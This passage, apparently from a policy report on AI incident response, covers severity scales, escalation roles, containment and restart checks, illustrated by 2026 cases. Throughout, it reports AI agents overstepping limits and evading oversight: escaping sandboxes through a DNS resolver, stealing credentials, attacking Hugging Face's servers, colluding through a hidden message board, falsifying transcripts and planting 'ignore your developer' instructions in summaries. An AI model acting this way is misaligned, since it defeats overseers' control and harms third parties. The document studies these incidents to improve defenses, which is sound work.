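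The rule for combining the scores also affects the ranking. If the highest-scoring dimension set the overall rating, as in INES, the weapons-help incident would rank first with 4, ahead of the breach with 3. A cap like the one INES puts on events without consequences would lower its rating. An average can understate a severe score on one dimension. With equal weights, an event that scores 4 on potential harm and 0 on everything else gets only 20 out of 100, the same as the visa applications.

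Separate ratings for actual and potential harm would be better. The breach would be rated "2 done, 3 possible" and the weapons help "0 done, 4 possible", which is more useful to a manager than 60 and 45. Perset and Aranda make a similar distinction for the OECD, with "serious hazard" as the potential-harm counterpart of "serious incident". Gomez and colleagues give an example where the two ratings differ. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was rated 2 to 3 out of 5, but an attacker could have raised it to 4 or 5.

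### How consistently people classify incidents

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies instead of a single one, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to every entry. Counting incidents is also difficult, because some entries describe one instance of harm and others hundreds, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), who include the database's founder, note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They found twelve entries for 2025 involving conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and these entries represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

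Researchers measure consistency by having several people label the same items independently, then calculating a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. These statistics correct for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Raters agree well on how to classify incidents when the categories are few and concrete. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 technical failures in AI services into four root causes, such as infrastructure and configuration failures. Two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and refined it where they disagreed. When raters later relabelled a sample of 31, kappa was 0.89.

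Coders agree less when a question calls for more judgement. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders classified 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm, but only moderate on how the system had failed and on which incidents to flag as worst cases. Judging potential harm is difficult in much the same way as flagging worst cases.

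Severity ratings are even less reliable. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated prompts that might lead language models to harm disabled people. Their agreement on severity was low, with an alpha of 0.43 to 0.56, and their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. These were test prompts, not incidents, so the numbers may not carry over. If the pattern does, a severity scale should rely on comparisons. It is easier to agree on whether an incident is worse than the visa applications than on whether it is a 2 or a 3, and a shared list of rated reference cases would let every developer make such comparisons.

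Language models can do some of the classification. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled how organisations had responded to AI incidents, and their labels overlapped less with each other (0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with a model's (0.76 and 0.81). The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, though this doesn't show that its labels were correct. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a model to rate harm in the AI Incident Database. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. Commentary in the original reports contributed to errors, so the tool rates severity from a bare list of the harms.

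A one-point error in a severity rating may not matter for research on trends, but it matters a great deal at a threshold. In the framework that Gomez and colleagues tested, Level 4 incidents count towards international escalation and Level 3 incidents do not.

### Pressure to rate low

A developer that rates its own incident also chooses its own deadlines, and perhaps whether its chief executive or a regulator hears about it. Staff can reach a low rating without lying, by choosing the milder of two plausible descriptions, as with P1 and P2 for the visa applications, or by treating unconfirmed harm as harm that did not happen.

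It helps to have someone else rate the incident, as CISA does with its own assessment of potential impact. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre goes further by having a committee of outside experts place major cyber events in one of five categories and publish its reasons (IT Brew, *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity*, 2025). Category 5 requires more than 136,000 affected organisations and losses above £5 billion. However, the committee only rates events afterwards, which is too late to help the people responding.

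For AI, the developer could make the first rating and an outside body could later review a sample, including incidents the developer rated low. Regulators should also avoid using the ratings to rank developers. The IAEA advises against using INES to compare operators or countries, because they report minor events differently and serious events are too rare for meaningful statistics. Ranking would also reward the developers that rated their incidents most leniently.

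### Severity in the first hours

INES allows a provisional rating, which the rater later replaces with a final one, explaining any difference. The provisional rating normally reflects what has happened so far, even if a much larger release is still possible. A responder who followed that rule would underrate almost every incident at the time when action could help most.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, shows how large the error can be. Using the illustrative scale and what they knew that day, responders might have scored the alert 0 for harm done, 2 for potential harm, 2 for lost control and 0 for the rest. With equal weights, the total score is 20, the same as for the visa applications, while the breach that followed scores 60.

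A range would have reflected the uncertainty better. Agents had already reached the internet in May, so nobody could be confident that outsiders were safe. If potential harm was from 2 to 4 and spread from 0 to 2, the score was between 20 and 40. Responders can use the width of the range to decide what to check next, in this case whether the agents had contacted anyone outside. Until they have checked, they should use the upper end to decide how fast to act.

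Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even a range. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate total harm when the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100, and they treat "unclassifiable" as a legitimate finding. A severity form should include that option, provided that choosing it speeds up the investigation instead of postponing it. For a few types of incident, responders shouldn't wait for a score. Gomez and colleagues would immediately escalate any incident in which a model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction, its weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.

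## Assigning roles and escalating an incident

A severity rating is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's responders noticed the agents' message board on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the warning never reached anyone who acted on it.

There is still little guidance on who should act in an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, leaves the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users to future work.

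### Roles at each stage

The table below is a proposal that combines the US guidance of October 2026, OpenAI's published plans and ordinary security practice. "Disputed" marks the powers that people disagree about most.

| Role | Report and triage | Internal emergency | Government involvement | International involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incident lead | Sets a provisional severity | Declares the emergency (disputed) and runs the response | Gives officials the facts | Answers foreign authorities' questions |
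| Safety and security teams | Review alerts and reports | Stop single runs (disputed), contain, investigate | Explain the evidence | Exchange technical details with foreign responders |
| Senior leadership | Hears appeals from overruled staff | Decides on wide shutdowns (disputed) | Makes sure notices go out | Warns other developers |
| Outside evaluators | Report what they find in tests | Check the developer's account | Advise officials | Compare evidence from several countries |
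| Business customers | Report odd behaviour, keep logs | Switch off the model in their own products | Report under their own sector's rules | Warn their customers abroad |
| Cloud providers | Report unusual traffic | Isolate machines or accounts (disputed) | Preserve records | Act wherever the machines are |
| Affected parties | Report to the developer | Protect their own systems | Go to the police or a regulator | Ask their own government for help |
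| Government agencies | Pass on tips | Stand by | Receive notice, perhaps direct the response (disputed) | Alert other governments |

Affected parties are in the weakest position in practice. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies ask developers to open channels for reports from affected third parties, but these only help a victim who knows whose agent is responsible. Hugging Face did not find that out until 20 July. A contact point shared by all developers would have let it ask them all at once.

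### Reporting a suspected incident

An escalation can begin with a staff member, an automated monitor or someone outside the company. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists all three, along with customer support tickets, regulators and the press. The monitor may be a language model. According to AI News, OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents.

Staff need permission to report before they are sure. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers AI safety concerns as well as ordinary misconduct, asks employees who are unsure whether something qualifies to "tell us anyway". But contractors must go to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. This could delay a report from a contractor who does not realise that what they saw is an emergency.

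Outsiders sometimes notice incidents that the developer has missed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises press coverage of an independent report that used data from the research firm Transluce. The report found that OpenAI agents hit a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and got around a filter that was blocking them. Outside researchers also flagged a possible attempt on a cryptocurrency exchange.

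### OpenAI's procedure of September 2026

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for deciding when to tell the public that a model has misbehaved. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. This is only partly true because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines for serious incidents. The new procedure also covers misbehaviour that has had no serious consequences.

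The selection criteria are still loose enough that two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a case qualifies. OpenAI calls the six cases it published that day "unexpected or concerning model behavior", and they range from invented data to unrequested uploads, so a case does not have to involve harm to outsiders. When the significance of a case is uncertain, the company favours disclosure. It also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

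Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. It may delay the details for security reasons, to meet legal obligations, or to give the owner of flawed software time to fix it, a practice called responsible disclosure. Employees who think the company should disclose a case but have been overruled can take it to senior leadership.

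The firm targets therefore apply to the simplest cases. The Hugging Face breach and the Medicare portal case both involved third parties and would probably have gone on the slow track. Also, if the time is counted from when reviewers choose a track, rather than from when an employee flags the case, a report could sit unread for weeks without missing a target.

These are also targets for publication, and a response has to be much faster. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, so a flagged case has to go to the incident lead the same day, whichever publication track it later takes.

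The route for overruled staff also has a weakness, because it ends with senior leadership, who have the most to lose from disclosure. The Next Web relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership learned of its agents' activity on a wiki weeks before it became public and kept it hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. If the report is right, an appeal to senior leadership would have achieved little. It would be better to let staff appeal to a body outside management. The OpenAI Foundation's board already has a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI consults on material changes to its governance framework.

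### Triage under load

Triage is the first sorting of reports into those that need action now, those that can wait and those that need none. The volume is already large. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources expected the total to grow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

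The number sounds worse than it is, because it includes failed attempts to get past safeguards, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Some come from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one such test, where escape was the only way to complete the task. Companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even low rates of misbehaviour produce thousands of episodes. But someone has to review each episode, or a reliable summary of it, before anyone can call it harmless. Reviewing 30,000 episodes at 20 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year.

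Triage can fail by escalating too late or too often, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 episodes are serious. A loose rule escalates 90% of the serious episodes and 2% of the harmless ones, while a strict rule escalates 70% and 0.2%.

| Rule | Serious, escalated | Serious, missed | Harmless, escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 27 | 3 | 599 |
| Strict | 21 | 9 | 60 |

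Under the loose rule, only about one escalation in 23 is serious, and senior staff who receive hundreds of false alarms will stop reading them carefully. Under the strict rule, about one escalation in four is serious, but three times as many serious cases are missed.

The right balance depends on what the next step costs. Let *p* be the probability that an episode is serious, *M* the cost of missing a serious one and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

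*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose missing a serious episode means losing 10,000 hours of work. If a false alarm takes two hours of a colleague's time for a second look, escalation is worthwhile once *p*, the probability that the episode is serious, passes 0.02%. If a false alarm wastes 100 hours because responders stop a test run, the threshold is about 1%. If it wastes 20,000 hours because the company halts all training, the threshold is 67%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why escalation should proceed in stages, with quick checks on slight suspicion and disruptive steps on strong evidence. At the 1% threshold for stopping a test run, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed to be 99% sure that the ExploitGym run was harmless before letting it continue.

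### Declaring an emergency and ordering a shutdown

A developer can let anyone on call declare an emergency and require the incident lead, plus someone from a different team, to cancel it. This is safer than reserving the power to declare for a senior manager, who sees the whole company and knows how disruptive a false alarm would be, but who may be asleep or may be in charge of the project the declaration would stop. To keep staff from hesitating, the company should make clear that declaring an emergency is a way to bring people together to look at the evidence, not an admission that a reportable incident has occurred.

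Staff also need to know which plan they are working under. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that breaks into a server could fall under both. One person should be responsible for each case from the first report until someone else formally accepts it.

The triggers for an emergency should be things that the person on call can see, without having to judge the model's motives or the eventual harm. A first list might be:

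- An agent reaches a network, account or machine that its operator had not opened to it.
- An agent obtains administrator rights or credentials that its task does not require.
- Agents that should work separately are communicating.
- An agent disables or misleads a monitor.
- Someone outside reports activity that staff can trace to the developer.

OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May and saw the message board in June. Under this list, each observation would have triggered an emergency response before the attack on Hugging Face.

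Authority to shut down a model should depend on how disruptive the shutdown would be. Responders can usually restart a test run the next day, so the on-call engineer should be able to stop one without asking for approval. Manual decisions can take hours. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses. As Parekh recounts from Fortune's reporting, a monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff stopped the training by hand two and a half hours later. That was faster than on 19 July, but people were still the slowest part of the process. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce them automatically. Automatic enforcement would remove most of the delay for test runs.

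Shutting down a public model is a harder decision, because hospitals, banks and thousands of other businesses may depend on it. Senior leadership should normally make this decision, but if nobody senior answers within a fixed time, say 30 minutes, it should pass to the incident lead. Senior leadership should also decide whether to pause all training. OpenAI paused all training for two weeks in late July and again on 26 September, six days after the DNS escape.

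Cloud providers can sometimes act sooner than the developer. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face from an application that Modal hosted for a customer. A host should be free to isolate a machine that is attacking others, but it could cause a second emergency if it switched off a developer's entire service on its own judgement.

### When government becomes involved

The law sets a deadline for telling a government about an incident, but a developer may need help well before then. The developer should call officials once an incident has reached someone else's systems, threatens lives, involves a weapon capable of mass casualties or includes the theft of model weights. In each case, the developer can no longer contain the consequences alone.

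Governments differ in what they can do after that call. Under California's SB 53, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. In June, after someone claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Mythos, the US government blocked foreign access to the company's top models, according to Parekh.

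*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) gives the best argument for a government role beyond receiving reports. It argues that technical experts can say what happened and how far it might spread, but have no special standing to decide which trade-offs society should accept. The proposal, which Xiyue describes as early-stage and written to invite criticism, divides the work by time. The handling of the Hugging Face breach after the alert of 19 July is a useful comparison.

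| Hours | Xiyue's proposal | OpenAI after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The developer preserves evidence, records what it observed separately from what it infers, and pauses access where possible | Responders began stopping the runs after five and a half hours |
| 6–24 | An independent evaluator checks the developer's preliminary account | Outside researchers published their review on 26 August |
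| 24–48 | Experts diagnose; officials decide whether to halt access and whom to warn | OpenAI decided what to halt |
| 48–72 | The public learns whether access is paused, who is investigating and when to expect more | OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July |

OpenAI kept close to this schedule on public communication, but no independent evaluator published a check of its account within a day. An evaluator can work that fast only if it already has a contract, secure access and staff on standby. Xiyue therefore puts most weight on what the parties arrange beforehand, including reporting thresholds, secure channels and a clear separation between the people who diagnose and the people who decide. In the preliminary report, investigators would rank the competing explanations, give their confidence in each and record disagreements, so that officials can see the uncertainty.

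The schedule fits a model that has shown a dangerous ability better than it fits agents that are still running. Xiyue's first-day questions are whether the model produced a new working exploit, whether it evaded monitoring and whether an outside user received usable information. For the Hugging Face breach, the more urgent questions were whether the agents were still active and whose systems they had reached. The agents took over several server clusters in under 13 hours, so they would have finished before officials could order a halt on the second day.

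This suggests that the developer should direct the technical response and stop the activity without waiting for permission. Officials should then have the power to extend a halt, forbid a restart or order a warning to others. They should rarely choose the technical steps, because they don't know the systems and a wrong order could destroy evidence or leave an agent running. Developers may object that they will report less readily if they could lose control of their own product by doing so. That risk is real and a good reason to limit the power to severe incidents, but it does not justify leaving the developer as sole judge of when the public is safe.

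### When other countries become involved

Governments have few tests for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (April 2026), Gomez, Ball and colleagues propose a flowchart that combines eight criteria for making this decision. They developed it after reviewing AI law and incident rules from fields such as nuclear safety, public health and finance, then tested it on ten documented incidents.

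The framework separates criteria from thresholds. A criterion is something to assess, such as the severity of harm, and a threshold is the value at which the result of the assessment changes, such as Level 4 on a five-level scale. The criteria stay fixed, but each jurisdiction can set thresholds to suit its tolerance for risk. A trigger is a condition that starts an escalation once someone observes it. Some triggers depend on a threshold, while others, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, don't require any measurement of harm.

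Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, summarise the sequence in plainer terms:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident outside the framework's scope, for example because it involves military use?
3. Does it meet an immediate trigger: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of weights or loss of the developer's control?
4. Should responders assess it alone or as part of a pattern?
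5. How severe is the harm?
6. Does stopping the spread require action in another country?
7. Could irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a risk that other developers or countries share?

The result is escalation, an alert or no action. Escalation mobilises several countries to act together. An alert offers information or help, for instance when a country lacks the expertise to investigate or cannot compel a foreign developer to fix the problem. The Medicare portal case would probably have justified an alert because the developer was American and the affected agency was Australian.

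In tabletop tests, the researchers walked each incident through the flowchart on paper. They asked whether it would have led to escalation, at which step, and what evidence people would have had at the time. They then changed the facts to see when the answer changed. The tests showed that some statutory thresholds are too hard to apply under time pressure. For example, one of the EU's tests for a serious incident is an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a responder would struggle to judge quickly. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable proxies in advance. A regulator might count the people to whom a faulty system has wrongly refused a benefit.

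Better rules would not have been enough in some of the cases. Definitions are weakest for manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control, where there is no agreement on what counts as one incident or how to measure it. Data are also scattered: the AI Incident Database lists the Pravda disinformation campaign as four separate entries. Intelligence analysts and journalists had to connect them because no developer's own systems showed signs of the campaign. Over a third of recent incidents have no known developer, so nobody can check whether they share a faulty model. Gomez and colleagues compare this with medicine, where regulators can trace an adverse reaction to a particular batch of a drug. AI records seldom show more than that an AI system caused harm.

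The incidents since April raise a different problem. The immediate trigger for loss of control may now be too sensitive. The Hugging Face breach would have met it and gone straight to international escalation, which seems right because agents were running code on another company's servers. But many episodes in Mills' report also involve a model escaping a sandbox or evading a monitor, and no foreign government could usefully respond to thousands of them. The trigger would work better if it required either that the developer cannot promptly stop the system or that the system has already acted outside the developer's network.

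It is also unclear who would receive an escalation. Gomez and colleagues leave the choice of institutions to later work. The EU's cyber crisis network, EU-CyCLONe, coordinates responses to incidents that affect two or more member states, but it covers AI only incidentally and does not extend outside the Union. Xiyue proposes that governments set up technical channels in advance and use them before anyone publicly blames another country. Without such a channel, a developer whose agents have broken into systems in five countries would have to find the right office in each one during the incident.

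## Stopping the harm, keeping the evidence and restarting

Switching everything off is often the quickest way to stop the harm, but it can destroy the records that show what happened. Restarting too early is also dangerous. After OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, agents were back on the internet by just after midnight.

### The cybersecurity cycle

NIST's guide SP 800-61 has long been a standard reference for security teams. Portland State University's course notes *Incident Response* list the older version's four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which feeds lessons back into preparation. Containment stops an intruder from going further, eradication removes the intruder and closes the way in, and recovery restores normal service.

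In April 2025 NIST (2025) finalised a third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which organises the work around the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework. Three come before an incident: govern (set policy and responsibilities), identify (list systems and risks) and protect (harden the systems). The other three are detect, respond and recover. Teams no longer wait until an incident is over to apply its lessons, so a team that discovers a weak password rule during an incident can change it that day.

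NIST plans to update SP 800-61 again in light of its May workshop and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the subjects that need more work. Until that update, the October 2026 guidance is the main federal adaptation for agents.

### Ten practices for agents

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has ten practices in five stages. The right-hand column shows where each stage would fall in the Cybersecurity Framework.

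| Stage | Practices | Closest framework functions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Govern, identify, protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Respond |
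| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Recover |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Parts of respond and recover |

Recovery changes the most. For an ordinary company, it mostly means restoring a service. The guidance's only recovery practice is to check whether it is safe to let the agents run at all, which fits its focus on training and testing. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the guidance is aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. A hospital that depends on a public model would need more help keeping its service going.

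The technical controls under the first practice are mostly familiar. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway. They should build ways to block or terminate agents quickly. Other controls respond to what agents did this year. Operators should discard infrastructure after one use and limit communication between agents to intended channels. Rebuilding the package server for every run would have erased the message board that OpenAI's agents kept for weeks, although agents within one run could still have used it.

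The agencies also tell operators to design their controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Under this guidance, a capable attacker inside the network is a normal condition of testing rather than the emergency it would be in ordinary security planning.

### Containment options

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies' guidance asks companies to write shutdown policies on when to take a model or a test offline. Companies then have to choose among measures with very different drawbacks. The speeds below are rough estimates for a developer that hosts the model itself and has prepared the measure in advance.

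| Measure | Speed | Cost to users | Reversibility | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account or revoke an agent's credentials | Seconds to minutes | One customer or one run | Easy | The user or agent may return under another identity |
| Remove tools or network access | Minutes | Agent products stop; plain chat continues | Easy | Anything already placed outside, and the behaviour itself |
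| Restrict a capability | Hours to days | Legitimate users in that field lose help | Easy, if someone reviews the restriction | Requests the filter fails to recognise |
| Return to an earlier model | Minutes to hours | Products built on the newer model may break | Usually easy | The earlier model may have the same flaw |
| Withdraw a model | Minutes, once someone decides | Everyone who relies on it | Service can return; lost customers may not | Related models and forgotten copies |
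| Pause training | Minutes to hours | None at first; later releases slip | Easy, from a saved version | Models already in use, and running evaluations |

Suspending an account works well if the harm comes from one customer. If the developer's own agent is responsible, the nearest equivalent is revoking its credentials, as OpenAI did on 5 July. The agent can still carry on if it has copied other credentials or created its own accounts, as OpenAI's agents did.

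Removing tools is usually a better first step against an agent, and it is what the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. Its framework matches containment to the type of system:

- For a simple chatbot, responders filter what goes in and comes out.
- If the chatbot has a memory, they reset it and isolate the session.
- If the system retrieves documents, they quarantine the source.
- For an agent, they disable tools and tighten authorisation.

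Cutting external connections is not enough if the agent is attacking the operator's own network, as OpenAI's agents were on 19 July.

Restricting a capability can hinder the people responding to an incident. Commercial models' filters, for example, blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators. A developer that tightens its cybersecurity filters during an incident should therefore give verified responders a way to retain access.

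Before returning to an earlier model, a developer has to work out which version is safe. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another during a training run in May, so a version saved in June could already have learned to do this. Withdrawing a model works only if the developer knows where every copy is. OpenAI identified one more saved version of its research model four days after it had stopped all use of the model. The Coalition's framework would have companies keep an inventory of models and datasets before an incident, so that responders have it when they need it.

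Pausing training, which looks like the most drastic step, would not by itself have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were running in an evaluation.

When an agent is already inside other systems, it is safer to start with a broad cut-off and narrow it as the facts become clearer. Responders should not try the table's measures in order, waiting to see whether each is enough. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets between the alert and the first shutdowns, an average of one every 21 seconds. Microsoft makes a similar point about chatbots, where a gap in a safety filter can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first.

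Broad cut-offs also do damage. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. Operators who cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. Good records therefore allow narrower containment, as well as helping the later investigation.

Waiting for permission also causes delay. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. A developer could authorise actions in advance by naming, in each row of a table like the one above, the person who may order that action without asking anyone.

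### What to keep

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the agent saw, what it did and what limits it was working under. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets a minimum of prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries to any retrieval system. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further. Combining the two and adding what the 2026 cases required gives this list:

- The full transcript, including the model's raw output and any written reasoning.
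- Every tool call, with its inputs and results, and separate logs from the tool or server that received it.
- The exact model version, a copy of its weights and the settings used to generate text.
- The configuration: standing instructions, permissions, network rules and which safeguards were on.
- The agent's stored memory and any documents it retrieved.
- The time of each event, the identity that performed it and an identifier for the session.

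Responders cannot recreate a missing transcript by running the agent again. Separate server logs matter because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts and obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Logs should go continuously to a store where agents cannot edit or delete them.

Storage limits what a developer can keep. Text takes up fairly little space, but if each of 1,200 agents has a virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, one copy of all that memory takes about 19 terabytes. Making a copy every minute would be impractical. The Coalition advises deciding at the design stage what to retain. It also calls for privacy controls on logged prompts, which may contain customers' personal information.

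### How shutting down destroys evidence

A computer's working memory holds running programs, open network connections and encryption keys, and its contents are lost when the power goes off. According to Portland State University's notes, the most common mistake in incident response is destroying evidence to stop the damage. The notes recommend isolating the machine, then copying its data, starting with the most short-lived, before removing the intruder.

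Test environments for agents make this worse because many are temporary, so ending a run may delete the whole virtual machine. The October guidance unintentionally adds to the problem by recommending single-use infrastructure. Operators can follow that advice safely only if the disposal process pauses while an alert is open.

The Coalition calls for forensic copies before containment. Following this literally on 19 July would have increased the harm, because at the average rate a 15-minute delay would have given agents another 43 secrets. The framework also lists purging conversation history as a containment step, which would erase evidence if responders did it before making the copies. Standard Intelligence, a compliance guide, has a more sensible rule, under which responders preserve evidence before rolling back or changing a system unless it is actively causing harm. The guide bases this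 rule on Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act, although that article concerns high-risk AI systems and restricts investigations that alter the system before authorities know about them.

Unlike ordinary malware, an agent needs new output from a model for every step, and the model usually runs on different machines from the sandbox. A developer can therefore stop the agent by withholding that output, which leaves the sandbox's files and memory intact. Programs that the agent has already started will keep running, so responders must cut the sandbox's network connections at the same time. They can then copy the memory and shut the machine down.

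This method fails if the agent can call another model or run a copy of its own weights elsewhere. Under the October guidance, operators should pay particular attention to channels for copying weights or running a model without monitoring.

### Tracing an action to an agent

Suppose ten agents use the same stolen password through the same server. The victim's log shows one account and one internet address. The developer can try to tell the agents apart by comparing the times in the log with its own transcripts, but this works only if the clocks are synchronized and the transcripts record the commands that actually ran. The attack on Hugging Face was harder to trace because it involved hundreds of agents, some of which worked through an application hosted by a third company.

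Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials would help responders trace activity to its source, as would a gateway that attaches a run number to each outgoing request. Neither is reliable once an agent steals another's credentials. Responders should record how confident they are in each link, for instance "this server, certain; this model, likely; this run, unknown".

Even perfect logs would not settle which agent was responsible. In July one agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others, and a different agent used them to log in. Stopping either agent alone would have left the group able to continue. To contain an incident like this, responders should trace the shared channel before they examine individual agents.

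AI tools can speed up this tracing, as they did for Hugging Face, but the Coalition warns that the tools can also become targets. Text written by the agents is another hazard. In one of the cases OpenAI published in September, a model wrote summaries that included instructions to ignore its developer's messages. A second model that reads such a summary might follow those instructions, so analysts should run that second model in isolation and without tools.

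### Checks before a restart

OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a good test case for any checklist. Responders had dealt with the compromise they found, but agents could still reach the internet and communicate with one another through the rebuilt server.

The company paused training twice, in late July and late September. The escape through a DNS resolver happened between the two pauses, so the work done during the first evidently did not close every way out. Monitoring caught the escape quickly, but staff took hours to stop the training by hand.

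Before agents run again, the developer should be able to show that:

- It has accounted for every saved version of the model and replaced every credential the agents could have read.
- Testers have tried to repeat the escape and failed, then looked for other routes, including services such as DNS that nobody thinks of as an internet connection.
- Nothing remains from the incident, such as accounts, scheduled programs, messages between agents or files stored with outside services.
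- A staged violation sets off an alert and an automatic stop within a fixed time.
- Transcripts from the incident have not gone into training in a way that rewards the behaviour.

The second check could have caught the July failure, and the fourth would have exposed the slow manual stop in September. The fifth is easy to overlook. The Coalition asks companies to track which user inputs enter their training data, and they should track agents' transcripts in the same way. If an agent scored well by cheating, training on that score could make cheating more likely.

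A clean trial run is weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of an escape in one run is *p*, the chance of no escapes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for large *n*, roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trial runs without an escape, a developer can be about 95% confident that the escape rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 escapes over the next 100,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that the agents will behave the same way after the trial as they did during it. Trial runs can reveal a failure, but the decision to restart has to depend mainly on barriers that hold even if an agent tries to escape.

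The Coalition recommends restoring a service in phases, with set criteria, heightened monitoring and leadership approval at key points. A developer could do this by starting with a few agents and no network access, then adding agents and connections separately to see which change causes a problem. The Coalition's tests focus on robustness, bias, performance and whether an attack still works, which suits a company restoring a compromised product. Its framework mentions rogue agents, but its example is an agent that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks". The October guidance puts containment first, which is the better priority for an agent that broke its limits without an attacker.

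According to Johnson, the federal guidance also calls for executives to learn the risks and then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. Their approval matters most for a restart, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident.

### Basic controls or a new problem?

Cybersecurity experts told CyberScoop that the summer's test environments lacked basic technical controls and outside monitoring of agents' access. The cases largely support this. Checking that the test environment was offline would have prevented Anthropic's models from reaching three real companies. A network rule that allowed access only to the practice form would probably have stopped the visa applications. Limiting OpenAI's package server to a fixed set of download sites would have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder.

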